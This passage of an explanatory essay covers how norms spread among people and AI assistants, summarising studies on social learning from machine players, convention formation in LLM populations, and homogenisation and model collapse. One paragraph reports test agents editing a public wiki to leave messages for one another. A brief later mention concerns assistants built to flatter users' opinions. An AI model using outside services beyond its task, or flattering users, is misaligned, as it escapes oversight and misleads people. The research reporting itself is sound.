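An experiment with real people shows how much a visible score helps. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues had 1,155 participants earn points by moving through networks. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach much larger rewards. People rarely found it, but a program did after practising on 1,000 networks.

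The researchers arranged participants into populations of five generations, each with eight players. In 15 populations, three of the first eight players were machines. Later players saw the average scores of five people or machines from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched how that player moved. The winning strategy lasted until the final generation in nine of the 15 populations with machines. Players discovered it in only one of the 15 populations without machines.

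About 87% of participants chose the highest scorer available. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones, so respect for AI can't explain their choices. In the researchers' simulations, a strategy was less likely to last when learners couldn't easily tell who was performing well. People usually can't easily tell who gives good moral advice, so an assistant's norms would need some other reason to persist, such as prestige, repetition or people's own approval.

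### Language models that copy each other

Assistants may also read text by other models, which could strengthen a norm before people encounter it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether groups of models could settle on a convention without a leader. In each round, two randomly chosen copies of a model each picked a letter, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

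Groups of 24 copies agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round with three of the four models, and later with the fourth. The copies usually kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. This was enough to spread one letter through the group. Some groups strongly favoured a letter even though individual copies with no memory had shown no preference. Testing one assistant at a time might therefore miss a norm that emerges when many interact.

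The researchers then added copies that always picked a different letter. The share of these copies needed to overturn the existing convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The copies had no special standing and, like the hub in the simulation of vocabulary, had influence because they never changed.

Stubborn bots can affect people too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a few bots acting partly at random helped people coordinate, and in which players who always cooperated helped sustain cooperation among others. Still, agreeing on a letter is much easier than agreeing on a moral norm, because nobody has a reason to object to a particular letter.

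A record from outside the laboratory shows more directly what models copy. In May and June 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and they used it to leave questions and answers for one another. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) compared what agents wrote under 1,201 usernames with what had been visible to them.

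The agents copied roughly in proportion to what was in view. If 20% of the last 30 usernames contained the word "Scout", about 20% of new ones did too. This isn't conformist bias, which would require the most common option to gain more than its share. The same pattern appeared in their choice of wording, for which the researchers used the formula

P = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here P is the probability of writing form A, ρ is form A's share of the examples in view, and μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities of using form A or form B out of habit. Habit mattered a lot for choices like capital letters but very little for terms the agents had invented on the wiki, so whoever wrote first could set the vocabulary for everyone who came later. Models might be similarly easy to steer on moral questions for which training has given them no habitual answer.

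De Marzo and colleagues could also separate visibility from popularity, because the wiki listed only recent edits. Among pages that had attracted similar numbers of agents, those with ten recent edits on the list were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, having a few previous authors roughly doubled the chance of being chosen, but having dozens more made no further difference. This pattern resembles an effect of exposure much more than the growing advantage that people with prestige have in Morgan and colleagues' formula.

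The fitted models reproduce most of the patterns without a term for prestige. But the usernames were new and carried little reputation, so the agents may have had little prestige to respond to.

### Whether convergence is likely

These simulations often assume one assistant, but people have several to choose from. Suppose 80% of people use an assistant. If they all use the same one, the chance that two randomly chosen people share an assistant is 64%. With two equally popular assistants, it falls to 32%. Competition could therefore preserve variety, provided the assistants differ. The models that Pires and colleagues tested differed on how to treat people with bad reputations, but almost all agreed on how to treat people with good ones, so switching assistants would make little difference to how people with good reputations are treated.

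In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had people write stories and invent scientific hypotheses with or without AI. As more people used the same assistant, average quality rose but the answers became more alike, especially when people copied the AI's answer. Using a mixture of models and letting people develop ideas with the assistant in smaller steps helped preserve variety. Someone who works through a family dilemma with an assistant may likewise keep more of her own view than someone who asks for a verdict.

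Personalised answers could also keep people apart, as the example with the cousins shows. But Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation may replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With one user and one assistant, their condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so either the user or the assistant would have to give the other's estimate more than its full stated weight. This condition is hard to meet, but an assistant designed to learn and flatter its user's opinions could come closer to meeting it.

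People may also start avoiding whatever they associate with AI, as the fall of "delve" suggests. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) treats this as people choosing among words as they ordinarily do, when the social meaning of some words may have changed because models spread them. In the worked illustration, avoidance would lower a, and could make it negative if people moved away from the assistants' view. However, a moral view is harder than a word to recognise as typical of AI.

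Fresh human writing may offer less protection as more training text comes from AI. Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describes how models retrained on their own output lose rare kinds of human content, and how people can cause this by using AI in ways that benefit them individually. In the illustration, if half the new training text came from assistants and repeated their current view, b would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. With a = 0.10, people and assistants would then settle at 78% instead of 70%. If assistants learned more from people, raising b to 0.20, the result would fall to 50%.

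Even text written entirely by people may reflect what assistants have already taught them. Developers could avoid this by also training every new model on an archive from before assistants existed. If the archive kept pulling the model towards its original 30% support for the wedding norm, people and assistants would both eventually return to 30%, however much people deferred in the meantime and even if they had good reasons to change their minds. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises a similar concern, that language models could preserve present-day norms by reproducing them around the world and shaping the data for later models.
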